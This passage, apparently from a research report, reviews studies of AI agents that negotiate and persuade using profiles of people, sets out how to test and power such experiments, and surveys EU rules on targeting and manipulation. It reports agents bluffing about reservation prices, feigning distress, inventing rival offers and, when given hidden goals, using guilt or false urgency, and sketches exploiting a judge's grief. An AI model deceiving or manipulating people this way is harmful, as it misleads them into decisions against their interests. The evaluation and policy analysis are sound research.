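An agent's own personality might matter as much as its reading of the other side's. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes varying an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps to see which combination works best against whom. The paper reports no new experiment, but the earlier research it reviews suggests the best combination depends on the situation. Agreeable people did worse when haggling over a fixed sum, but not when the two sides could find trades that helped both.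 Displays of anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives to a deal. If the best combination does depend on the situation, a profile of the other side could help an agent choose its manner as well as its offers.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that a model's strength mattered more than its bargaining style. Claude models interviewed 69 of the company's employees, then bought and sold belongings on their behalf. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Agents told to bargain aggressively did not get significantly better prices once the researchers accounted for sellers' higher asking prices.

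The employees whose agents used the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for the stronger model. Someone who loses money because the other side has a better profile might be equally unaware. But these agents bargained only with other agents, and Anthropic did not test profiles of the other side.

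None of these experiments compared an AI system's results with and without access to a human negotiator's past emails or deals, which is the test vendors of negotiation profiles would need to pass.

### Bluffing, distress and secret data

Negotiators expect each other to bluff, which makes honesty hard to score. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another model rate informed agents on how truthfully they described their own reservation price. The scale ran from 0 for outright lies, through 2 for withholding information without lying, to 4 for being helpful even against their own interest. Informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they were mostly misleading. In one negotiation where neither side knew the other's limit, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

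A low score on this scale is not necessarily a serious wrong by the ordinary standards of haggling. A buyer who hears "I can't go below $9,000" knows it may be untrue and can test it by offering less. False claims about facts are harder to defend, because a buyer may have no way to check whether the seller has invented a rival offer or hidden a cracked engine, and may pay more than the car is worth. Shah and colleagues found that people invented an alternative in 3% of negotiations, and the model o4-mini in 7%.

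Pretending to be in distress falls between bluffing and making a false claim. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) cites an earlier study in which tactics such as pretending to be desperate raised an AI agent's payoff by 20%. In Project Deal, one employee asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent wiped away an imaginary tear while haggling over a folding bicycle and got the price down from $75 to $65. Anyone could see this was an act. But if a seller lowered the price because they believed a similar story about unpaid rent, the discount would be a gift obtained by deception.

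Offers to sellers in real distress are harder to judge. Suppose a profile shows that a seller must raise money by Friday to pay for an operation. A buyer who offers a low price for immediate cash did not cause the emergency, and the offer may be the best one the seller has. A rule against such offers could leave the seller with none. But the seller can hardly refuse, so the buyer can take nearly all of the gain. Software makes this more troubling because a company could search thousands of sellers for the most desperate, while a private buyer would find one only by luck.

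It seems reasonable to distinguish between benefiting from someone's weak alternatives, as a buyer does by offering the seller a low price, and making it harder for them to think. Calling the seller repeatedly on the night before the operation and demanding an immediate answer makes it harder for the seller to think, and is much closer to manipulation.

How a negotiator obtained the information also matters. A buyer may fairly notice that a house has been on the market for eight months. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes a sales agent that chats with a shopper about headphones and does not ask about budget unless the shopper raises it. A second agent then reads the conversation and estimates the most the shopper would pay. A good salesperson makes similar guesses, but the shopper can see the salesperson and knows to be careful. A shopper chatting with the agent may not suspect that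 a question about sound quality will affect the price.

Negotiators can protect themselves against bluffs by doubting what they hear and getting other offers, but they can't guard against data collection they don't know about. The students who bargained with the robot had agreed to take part in a study, whereas customers filmed by a shop's hidden camera would not have consented.

A negotiator's own AI agent may also leak private information. A buyer's agent needs the buyer's limit to recognize an acceptable deal, but Hua and colleagues found that leading models may reveal such information without being asked. Some of the sellers in Shah and colleagues' house negotiations disclosed their lowest price early, against instructions. Using a number that an agent discloses unprompted is like acting on a careless remark by a human representative, while tricking the agent into revealing it is closer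 to reading the other side's private notes.

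## How to test whether a model has this capability

An evaluation has to measure four things: whether the model can infer a person's profile from their records, whether it can predict what the person will choose, whether it can gain influence by acting on the profile, and whether it uses manipulative means to do so. These need separate tests because a model can do well on one and badly on the next. The Salesforce agents that bargained over a car correctly inferred the other side's priorities but got no better terms. A model can also gain influence from a profile honestly, for example by citing precedents that a judge has found convincing before.

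Researchers can check an inferred profile against what people say about themselves, and a prediction against what those people later choose. To measure influence, researchers need an experiment in which only some people receive messages based on their profiles. To detect manipulation, they have to examine the messages and the model's other actions, such as requesting that a hearing be held when the judge will be tired.

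### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people (3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India). They measured how often the model used manipulative tactics (propensity) and how far it changed people's beliefs or actions (efficacy).

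Each participant considered a question about public policy, personal finance or health. In the finance task, for instance, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. The researchers randomly split participants into three groups of roughly equal size:

- The first group talked with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
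- The second group talked with a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- The third group read one-sided information cards and did not talk with an AI.

Conversations lasted at least five turns. Participants rated their position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers recorded whether people became more convinced of their original view or switched sides. They then offered everyone two chances to act. In the policy task, people could agree to sign a petition and could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the other tasks, they could ask to see an adviser. They could also stake their bonus on their investment plan or give up part of it for a trial of a food supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

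On public policy, both versions of the model did better than the cards at strengthening and reversing beliefs and at getting people to agree to sign, but not at getting donations. In finance, both did better at strengthening and reversing beliefs and at getting people to stake their bonus. The model did worst in health. Without instructions to manipulate, it was less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief, and neither version changed what people did. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

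To measure propensity, a second AI model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. Yet the model instructed to manipulate was not significantly better at changing people's beliefs or actions on public policy. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged a group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

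Counting manipulative tactics therefore does not show how much a model influences people. A change of belief does not show manipulation either, because the efficacy measure includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. The 8.8% comes from a model that the researchers had given a hidden goal, so it is not a rate for ordinary use.

The results also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the United States or the United Kingdom, 22 showed a significant difference, so a laboratory that tests a model only on Americans learns little about its effect on Indians.

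None of the three groups gave the model profiles of the participants, so they did not test what it can do with knowledge of a specific person. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalized techniques to future work. A model that was good at exploiting a person's recent bereavement could get the same scores as one that ignored it.

### Simulated clients with known profiles

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question, but with simulated people. The AI model DeepSeek-v3.2 played nearly 700 clients, each based on a written profile of personality, way of speaking and other traits. The model under test had three turns to change a client's opinion in a debate, help a client in counseling think more positively, or get a client to agree to an everyday request, such as a lift to the airport. DeepSeek-v3.2 also scored the persuasive effect on a nine-point scale.

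The researchers tested ten models without the client profiles, and the best, GPT-5.1, averaged 5.79. When they gave the models each client's full profile and instructions to plan with it, the effect in debates rose by 18% on average. They also tested two of the models with the profile of the client least similar to the real one.

| Persuader and task | No profile | Wrong profile | Right profile |
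|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, debate | 3.51 | 3.67 | 4.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, counseling | 4.53 | 4.52 | 4.69 |
| Qwen3-8B, everyday request | 4.12 | 3.02 | 5.09 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, debate | 4.81 | 5.17 | 5.87 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, counseling | 5.25 | 5.44 | 5.50 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, everyday request | 3.34 | 3.08 | 4.53 |

Testing a model with the wrong profile helps show how much of its improvement comes from knowing the client, which can't be learned by only comparing scores with and without a profile. In debates, DeepSeek gained 1.06 points from the right profile and 0.36 from the wrong one, so about a third of its improvement did not depend on knowing the client. Having any profile may have prompted it to plan more carefully or write more concretely. In counseling, where its gain was small, the wrong profile produced three quarters as much improvement as the right one. For everyday requests, where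 a good answer depends on the client's circumstances, the wrong profile lowered both models' scores.

The right profile in this test is also better than any real one could be, because it gives the persuader the same text that DeepSeek used to play the client. A campaign's file on a voter is incomplete and partly out of date, and the voter doesn't base their behavior on it.

Han and colleagues also tested the ability to infer a profile. They trained a small model to guess the client's profile from the conversation. DeepSeek's average score was 4.47 without a profile, 5.05 with the guessed profiles, and 5.30 with the true ones. Yet the guesses DeepSeek received scored only 50% to 52% for similarity in meaning to the true profiles, while deliberately wrong profiles scored 43% to 48%. Similarity scores therefore need a baseline, as accuracy scores do, and they seem to be a poor guide to whether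 a profile is useful for persuasion.

### How well simulated people match real ones

Testing a model on simulated people is cheap and avoids the risk of misleading real ones, but a technique that works on a simulated person may not work on a human.

Han and colleagues checked their simulated clients against real ChangeMyView debates, in which posters mark the replies that changed their minds. They removed the poster's last message from each debate, had the simulated client write it instead, and scored how persuaded the client seemed. If we pick one debate that changed the real poster's mind and one that did not, there is a 67% chance that the client seemed more persuaded in the first. Without a profile the chance is 60.5%, and guessing would give 50%.

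In a small follow-up, five people wrote profiles of themselves and debated an AI model, which then debated simulations built from those profiles. Over 50 conversations, the average effect was similar for the people (4.94) and the simulations (4.77), but the correlation between the paired scores was only 0.45. Simulations can therefore get the average roughly right even when they are often wrong about which person a given argument would move, and a test of personalization depends on predicting that correctly.

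Simulated people can also be persuaded by things that would not persuade a human. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with real people, who rated their belief after every message. About half barely changed their ratings, while the rest changed theirs a good deal early on and then drifted partway back. The researchers then tried several persuaders on simulated people, including a program that only repeated that the claim was true or false. Ordinary simulations changed their ratings more in response to this program than to GPT-5's arguments. In a debate on internet censorship, one simulation hardly responded to GPT-5, but its rating went from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 after bare repetition.

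This changed which models looked dangerous. When six persuaders competed, the repeating program came first or second on the ordinary simulations, ahead of most of the leading AI models. But it came last on a more structured simulation, which kept a network of related beliefs and updated it after each argument. An AI judge scored the structured simulation 81 out of 100 for how humanlike it was, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for the ordinary simulations.

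A simulation can sound human and still not match a particular person. When Moore and colleagues compared simulations with real people who had started from similar beliefs, the average error was 0.143 for the structured version and 0.145 for the ordinary ones. They treat this comparison as a pilot because it covered one topic and 76 people.

Using simulated participants can also change measures of propensity. When Akbulut and colleagues ran some of their policy conversations with simulated participants, the model used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people. Simulations are useful for finding failures quickly and choosing which experiments to run, but they are not enough on their own to conclude that a model is safe or dangerous.

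### Predicting real changes of mind

Researchers can also test this capability on real people with data from the ChangeMyView forum, where many posters have left years of earlier comments. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, gave AI models a post and a reply and had them predict whether the reply would change the poster's mind. They trained one component to search the poster's history for relevant comments and another to summarize those comments as a profile. No poster appeared in both the training data and the test, so the system could not succeed by memorizing individual posters.

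With these profiles, the F1 score of Llama-3.3-70B rose from 33% to 47%. But successful replies are rare, and F1 can improve just because a model predicts success more often. AUC, the chance that the model rates a successful reply above an unsuccessful one, avoids this problem and is loosely related to q. Adding the poster's history raised it from 65.4% to 68.3%. For GPT-4o mini, AUC fell by about one percentage point.

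Summaries written for other purposes often led to worse predictions than no profile, and profiles based on demographics did poorly. When Park and colleagues ranked each poster's past comments by how much they improved predictions, the rankings from different models were almost unrelated. The models ought to agree more if the rankings reflected what matters to the poster, so much of the measured usefulness may be due to chance or quirks of each model.

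This test measures prediction, and a model that recognizes a persuasive reply may be unable to write one. Forum users also choose whom to reply to and what to say, so the data can't show how the poster would have responded to a different argument.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied both influence and prediction in one experiment. In it, 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In four of the six groups, the model had a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as selling risky investments, or meant to benefit the user. In half of the groups, the model had a profile of the person's demographics, personality, moral values and life goals.

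Beliefs moved further when the hidden aim was harmful. The profile made no significant difference, whichever kind of aim the model had. This is weak evidence against a gain from personalization, because individual changes varied widely (a standard deviation of about 22 points on a 100-point scale) and each side of the comparison had only about 340 people with a hidden-aim model. A study of that size can reliably detect only gains of about 4.7 points or more, and the average movement across all six groups was 3.3 points. The researchers' software also picked manipulative tactics at random for the model to use, so the profile may have had little influence over the choice of tactic.

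Shen and colleagues then asked four AI models to read each conversation and predict the person's final belief. Predicted and actual belief changes had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46. Adding personal details helped one model slightly and made almost no difference to the others. Four existing methods for detecting manipulation were poor at predicting how far beliefs moved. This agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) does not always match how well it succeeds (efficacy).

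### Three groups that isolate the gain

An experiment can measure the personalization gain by comparing three versions of the same model. The first has no profile and writes the best general message it can. The second has another participant's profile, and the third has the recipient's own. Everything else should be identical, including the issues, message length and the instruction never to mention the profile. Neither the participants nor the scorers should know who is in which group.

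Some experiments can't measure the gain because they lack such groups. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) personalized the messages from every AI model it compared and gave only the control group an impersonal text. Any difference from the control group could come from the profile or just from reading a persuasive message.

The arithmetic from the beginning shows what each comparison isolates. Suppose again that an argument succeeds 60% of the time if it suits the person and 30% if it doesn't. This time, the first kind of argument suits 80% of people, and the profile is right 90% of the time for both groups of people.

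| Version of the model | Chance that the argument suits the person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 80% | 54% |
| Another person's profile | 64% | 49% |
| Right profile | 90% | 57% |

The gain from personalization is three points, the difference between using the right profile and using no profile. The right profile beats another person's profile by nearly eight points, but about five of those come from the wrong profile lowering performance. A study that compared only right and wrong profiles would make the gain look more than twice as large as it is.

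The test still needs a group with another person's profile, as DeepSeek's debates show. A real model may write differently whenever it has a profile, even a useless one. If the group with the wrong profile does better than the group with no profile, part of the apparent gain comes from the extra instructions and planning. Only comparing the right profile with a wrong one can show whether it matters whose profile the model has.

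Researchers should pick the other person at random, because using an opposite makes an effect easier to detect but exaggerates its size. Han and colleagues used the least similar profile they had. The donation experiments in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* used an opposite, so a religious, conservative older man would see an appeal written for a young, secular woman on the left. In the symmetric case, where half of people respond to each kind of argument, a random person's profile performs the same as guessing, so the true profile beats it by (q − 1/2) × d. An opposite profile leads to the unsuitable argument whenever the true profile leads to the suitable one, which doubles the difference to (2q − 1) × d.

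The donation experiments are still a good model for other parts of the design. The 658 people in the first study and 642 in the second each saw general, matched and mismatched appeals without knowing which were which. They could donate real money from a ten-cent bonus. In the second study, each matched appeal received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for each general appeal and 11.0% for each mismatched one. Participants rated the AI-written matched and general appeals as equally persuasive, so ratings alone would not have shown the gain in donations.

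To test for manipulation as well, researchers could run the three versions with and without an instruction to use only honest, relevant reasons. If the right profile helps only without the instruction, the model may be using it to manipulate. If it helps as much with the instruction, much of the gain may come from choosing relevant reasons. Raters using a list of tactics like Google DeepMind's would record that a message appealed to fear, but not that the model chose this fear because of something in the profile. They therefore need to first score the messages without seeing the profile, then compare the messages with it.

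One experiment can test both inference and prediction. Before the model writes to the person, researchers can have it record its inferences about what the person cares about and its prediction of how they will respond. If the model fails, the researchers can then see whether it misread the person or made poor use of an accurate profile.

### How many people it takes

Small gains require large experiments. Let g be the gain the researchers want to detect and p the share of people who do what the message asks. The usual approximation for the number of people per group is

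**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / g²**

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, so if there is no real gain, chance will produce a significant result 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the study will detect a real gain of size g four times out of five. When p is near 50%, the formula reduces to about 3.92 / g².

Detecting a five-point gain takes 3.92 / 0.05², or about 1,570 people per group, and detecting a two-point gain takes 3.92 / 0.02², or about 9,800. With three groups, the totals are roughly 4,700 and 29,400, and adding the honest instruction doubles them. If Google DeepMind's whole study were split into three groups and devoted to one yes-or-no outcome, it could reliably detect gains of about 3.4 points or more.

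Tests that measure belief ratings need fewer people than tests that measure yes-or-no actions. If changes in belief have a standard deviation of 22 points, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment, detecting a two-point difference takes about 1,900 people per group. But a laboratory usually cares more about whether people sign, pay or vote than about how they rate their beliefs. Having each person respond to several messages also reduces the number needed, because researchers can compare each person's responses with one another.

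A study that finds no significant gain should report the largest gain it could have missed. For example, a study with 200 people per group has a good chance of detecting a gain only if the gain is 14 points or more.

### Why not test it on judges?

Researchers can't run this experiment on sitting judges in real cases. They would be randomly choosing which litigants face a brief designed to exploit the model's information about the judge, without those litigants' consent. If the experiment worked, someone might lose a home or custody of a child because of it. Telling the judge afterwards would not undo the ruling, and might give the losing side grounds to reopen the case. The experiment would also need 4,700 willing judges, which few court systems could supply.

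Judges could instead volunteer to decide invented cases, which would have to be legally close. The model would build each judge's profile from that judge's published opinions, and the wrong profile from another volunteer's. Four hundred judges deciding 12 short cases each would produce 4,800 rulings, about enough to detect a five-point gain if the rulings were independent. Rulings by the same judge are not independent, but if every judge received all three kinds of brief, strict and lenient judges would affect each group equally. In France, researchers would need legal advice on building profiles from published decisions, even with the judges' consent.

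Retired judges and arbitrators are the next best substitute, since they have relevant experience and no pending cases. Law students are easier to recruit, but they have no long record of decisions for a model to learn from. Researchers can use old cases to test predictions about real judges, such as which opinion a Supreme Court justice wrote, but these cases can't show whether a different brief would have changed the ruling. Simulated judges are the weakest substitute, since the simulated justices described earlier were too agreeable.

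Voters and negotiators are easier to study because researchers can give them real but small stakes. A volunteer can bargain over $20 or decide whether to give up part of a bonus. The small stakes limit what volunteers can lose, but the results don't show what the same person would do in a house sale.

### Consent and debriefing

People who know exactly how a model will try to influence them may resist it, so these experiments usually withhold some information from participants. Shen and colleagues told participants in the consent form that they would talk with an AI and would learn more at the end. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers avoided extreme topics such as self-harm. Afterwards, they revealed the model's hidden aim and let participants ask to have their data removed.

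Google DeepMind's researchers misled participants about more things, including whether the campaign groups and the investment platform existed. An internal ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the study. At the end, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to check that they understood it. The quiz is a useful precaution because people about to be paid may click through a page of text without reading it.

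Participants should agree in advance to the use of their records. If the model will be given one participant's profile as the wrong profile for another, the first participant should agree to that too. The instruction not to mention the profile then also protects privacy, because the model might otherwise tell one participant about another's illness.

In the debriefing, researchers should tell participants what the profile contained, how the model used it and which of the model's claims were false. Telling them only that the model was trying to persuade them would not correct a false belief about a vaccine. Researchers should measure beliefs again after the debriefing, since the effects of covert persuasion can last for weeks, as they did in the social media experiment.

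An honest debriefing can upset participants. If a model inferred from a judge's opinions that she was grieving and used this in a brief, the researchers would have to tell her. They can avoid much of this distress by removing grief, illness and family trouble from the profiles beforehand, but they would then learn little about a persuader who leaves those details in.

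## How the capability can be restricted

Governments, courts and AI companies can restrict the data that goes into a profile, the making of the profile, its use to influence somebody, and the AI model itself. The formula for the personalization gain, (q − 1/2) × d, helps to compare these restrictions. Withholding data lowers q, the accuracy of the profile. If d, the difference in response, is 30 percentage points, lowering q from 70% to 60% halves the gain from six points to three. A ban on manipulative messages doesn't change q, but it can lower d by removing the messages that work best on a particular person. Neither restriction weakens a message that is persuasive without personalization.

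Two requests about Judge Lind, the invented judge in the hospice case, are a useful test for any restriction. One lawyer asks an AI model to summarize her published rulings on a certain kind of motion. Another asks it to search her rulings, the press and her family's social media for private weaknesses to exploit. A good restriction would allow the summary, which is ordinary preparation, and stop the search, which few people would defend.

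### Withholding the data

The strictest data rules in this area protect voters. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) lets organizations use personal data to target political ads online only if they meet three conditions:

- The organization that controls the data collected it from the voter directly.
- The voter gave explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
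- The targeting does not involve profiling with sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion, health or ethnic origin.

The rule on collection bars the use of purchased voter files and the kind of data about a person's friends that Cambridge Analytica obtained. Voters who refuse consent must still be able to use the online service, without political ads. If their browser or device signals a refusal, the service may not keep asking for consent. Nobody may target political ads at people they know to be at least a year below voting age. A party can still send a newsletter to its members and subscribers, as long as it does not use personal data to choose who gets which message.

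The regulation defines political advertising broadly, including messages designed to influence an election, a referendum, or a legislative or regulatory process. An ad campaign about a pending bill therefore counts. But the preamble limits legislative and regulatory processes to those that produce decisions binding people generally, so the rules would not cover a company's letter to an official about one permit or a brief to a judge.

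The regulation has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission. Google and Meta responded by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU, according to press reports listed in the encyclopedia entry *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The law did not require this, since it allows untargeted ads, and targeted ones with consent. The withdrawal removed general messages along with personalized ones, which probably hurts a new party with few followers more than an established party with a long mailing list. The entry also records warnings that the law's broad definition of political advertising could discourage charities from advertising about abortion or domestic violence when a related bill is under discussion.

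The conditions on targeting cover only online advertising, so they do not apply to a canvasser with a printed list, although general data protection law does. They also do not apply to a persuasive message that everyone sees.

Requiring consent would work poorly for judges, because a judge who could refuse to let anyone study her rulings could escape public scrutiny. Protecting particular kinds of data makes more sense. An American law already hides federal judges' home addresses, and a legislature could extend it to medical records and other family details. That would make it harder to search for Judge Lind's weaknesses without affecting the summary of her rulings. It wouldn't cover information already in the newspapers, such as her husband's death notice. It would also make it harder for a lawyer to find out whether the judge's son works for the builder, which is a legitimate reason to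 research her family.

### Restricting the profile

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, for instance by predicting their behavior, health or interests. Using AI to predict how Judge Lind will rule fits that definition, and the GDPR covers her rulings even though they are public.

The GDPR has no general ban on profiling, but an organization needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. It must also treat people fairly and build data protection into its systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that these duties apply whether or not the organization uses AI. In most EU countries, a lawyer preparing a case could probably defend the summary of Judge Lind's rulings as a legitimate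 interest. A search for ways to exploit her would be much harder to defend.

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, which organizations generally may not process without explicit consent or another exception. But these categories do not match what a manipulator would look for. Grief, for example, may not count as health data, although a diagnosis of depression does. The GDPR does not protect data about the dead, so the husband's illness counts only as far as it reveals something about the judge. The lawyer might invoke the exception for data needed to bring or defend a legal claim, though it is difficult to see why a claim about a delayed building would require knowledge of the judge's mental health.

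Some of the best-known GDPR rights help little here. People can object to decisions that software alone makes about them, but in this case Judge Lind is the one making the decision. She can object to the profiling itself if she learns that the profile exists, but the organization may continue if it needs the data for a legal claim. The GDPR normally requires organizations to tell people when they collect their data from other sources, but it makes an exception for information covered by professional secrecy, and a lawyer's case file may well qualify.

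The EU's political advertising rules are stricter than the GDPR because they forbid profiling with sensitive data for online political ads even with a voter's explicit consent. An EU campaign that used voters' initial views on an issue to target online ads, much as the British experiments used them to tailor arguments, would break this rule because it would be profiling people by their political opinions. A campaign could still use a voter's age or occupation with consent, but these reveal little about one person's opinions.

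France's ban on profiling judges also restricts the profile, but it fits the less troubling of the two requests better. It prohibits using names in published decisions to analyze a judge's professional practices, which is exactly what the summary does. Searching social media for signs of loneliness is not an analysis of professional practices and may not involve published decisions. The GDPR would still apply to that search, but the French offense might not.

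### Records without names

A ban that depends on names is easy to get around with a language model. Suppose a lawyer deletes Judge Lind's name from 40 of her rulings and asks a model what kinds of argument persuade the person who wrote them. The model can still answer, because the only information it needs beyond the rulings is that the same judge wrote all 40. The profiles that helped models predict Supreme Court justices in Zheng and colleagues' test had no names either.

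A provider that blocked requests containing judges' names would stop a member of the public who types in a name out of curiosity, but not a law firm that uploads its own files. It would also block a student who asks what a famous judge wrote about free speech.

Under French law, deleting the names from the 40 rulings may not protect the lawyer. If the lawyer used the names in published decisions to collect the rulings, that was already a reuse of the judge's identity. But the company that runs the model sees only 40 anonymous documents, so it cannot tell how the lawyer collected them. They might come from hearings the firm attended, which would involve no published data.

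Courts could remove judges' names before publication, but this would mainly stop outsiders from grouping rulings by judge. Lawyers who often appear before Judge Lind would still know which rulings are hers.

### Banning manipulative uses

The EU's AI Act contains two bans on certain means of influence, both of which have applied since February 2025. According to *Chapter II*, a reference page on the Act's prohibitions, breaking them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, and consent does not make a prohibited practice lawful.

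Article 5(1)(a) deals with manipulation and deception. Its main elements are:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The objective or the effect is to distort a person's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, either to that person or to somebody else.

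A lawyer might ask for a late hearing because an AI profile suggests that Judge Lind is tired by then. The AI system advises the lawyer, who then makes the request, so it is unclear whether the system "uses" a technique on the judge. The ban applies more clearly to a chatbot that talks to its target than to a confidential adviser.

Tiredness can plausibly impair a judge's ability to make an informed decision, and the words "objective or effect" mean that a regulator could point to the purpose of the request. Proving that she would have ruled differently is much harder. Suppose tests showed that a technique raises a party's chance of winning from 45% to 51% and never causes a loss. Out of every 51 wins, 45 would have happened anyway, and nobody could tell which six the technique caused.

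The harm element is more helpful because it includes harm to other people. A serious financial loss to the builder could count even if the judge lost nothing.

The Act probably doesn't prohibit ordinary advocacy and advertising. According to Recital 29, part of its preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation. This protects sellers who emphasize what a customer cares about, but leaves borderline cases to regulators and courts.

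Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities, whether or not the technique is deceptive. But the vulnerability must result from the person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). Grief and tiredness are not on that list. The system must also materially distort the person's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A judge with early dementia might be covered because of a disability. So might a house seller who needs money by Friday for an operation, if an AI system finds such sellers and pressures them into terrible deals. It is less clear that the article would cover a low offer that only reflects the seller's weak position.

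Neither ban prohibits making a profile. The lawyer could finish searching for Judge Lind's weaknesses and keep the results on file without breaching Article 5. The Act also exempts individuals from its duties on users when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. A private buyer who profiles the owner of a house may therefore be exempt, while a property company would not be.

Regulators have little experience with these bans. In a review written a year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement action and that responsibility for enforcement was split among many national authorities.

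### High-risk systems in courts and elections

The AI Act also has a category of high-risk systems, which are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Its list of high-risk areas includes elections and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains how the Commission would interpret these two entries.

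The justice entry covers AI that helps a court, or someone acting on its behalf, to research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers similar tools for arbitrators and other bodies whose decisions have legal effects. It does not cover tools for the parties, their lawyers or the experts they hire, because none of them act on behalf of the court. Software is therefore high-risk if it helps Judge Lind find precedents that fit the facts, but not if it helps a lawyer predict which precedents will persuade the judge.

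The election entry is much broader. It covers AI systems intended to influence whether or how people vote, if voters are directly exposed to the output. The draft gives the example of a chatbot that talks with voters to win support for a candidate, which is close to what the Wisconsin campaign used. The entry also covers software that targets political ads and AI tools that recommend a party based on a voter's answers. Coverage depends on the system's intended purpose, whether or not it succeeds.

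By contrast, the draft leaves out systems that schedule rallies, select campaign topics, predict who will donate, or draft slogans for a party to review and deliver itself. The resulting boundary is odd. A chatbot that sends a voter a message based on that voter's profile is high-risk, but if the software only drafts the message and a volunteer sends it, the vendor can argue that voters are not directly exposed to the output, even though they read much the same words. That argument might fail, because the Commission also wants regulators to assess connected systems as a whole.

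General chatbots are outside the election category if they have adequate safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice and offering only neutral information. Providers can sometimes exempt a system in the category from the requirements by showing that it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people.

None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) amended the Act to move the start of the requirements for courts and elections from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Only one of the standards was out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it keeps up to date.

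Another high-risk entry, emotion recognition, may matter more for face-to-face persuasion. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about the body or physical behavior. A headset that reads pupil size to adjust an argument or a negotiating robot that reads faces could fall under this entry. Inferring a judge's mood from her written opinions would not, because the Act's examples of biometric data include facial images and fingerprints but not writing style.

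### Telling the target

Disclosure rules allow profiling but prevent it from being secret. Under the EU's political advertising rules, anyone who uses personal data to target online ads must state alongside each ad which groups it targets, what kinds of personal data they used and whether AI was involved. They must also publish their targeting policy, keep records and assess the risks to people's rights every year. If journalists, researchers, election observers or rival political actors request the targeting information, they must provide it free of charge.

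Letting rivals see whom a campaign targets is valuable, because an opponent who knows that it is targeting older homeowners can answer its arguments. But a description of the target group does not show what a chatbot said to each voter, so a useful disclosure rule for chatbots would also have to cover the conversations, with voters' personal details removed.

It is unclear how much a notice protects the person who reads it, because the virtual-reality experiment could not separate the effect of disclosure from fatigue. A notice also protects better against some methods than others. Judge Lind can easily refuse a late hearing once she knows why the lawyer wants it, but a notice protects her much less from an appeal to her grief.

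Courts could require lawyers to disclose that they used an AI profile of the judge. The opposing lawyer could then ask what the profile contains or object to a suspicious request. Disclosure would be a modest burden if the profile only summarizes published rulings, though lawyers would resist handing over preparatory work that is normally confidential. If the profile is a file of private weaknesses, telling the judge about it could make matters worse, because learning that one side has studied her bereavement and her finances might feel like a threat. It would be safer to send such a disclosure to another judge or to the body that disciplines lawyers.

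Requiring businesses to disclose the profiles they use in negotiations would give away their strategy. They could more easily accept a duty to disclose how they collected the data. For example, a seller could tell shoppers that a second AI agent is reading their chat to estimate what they would pay, without revealing the estimate.

### What the laboratories forbid

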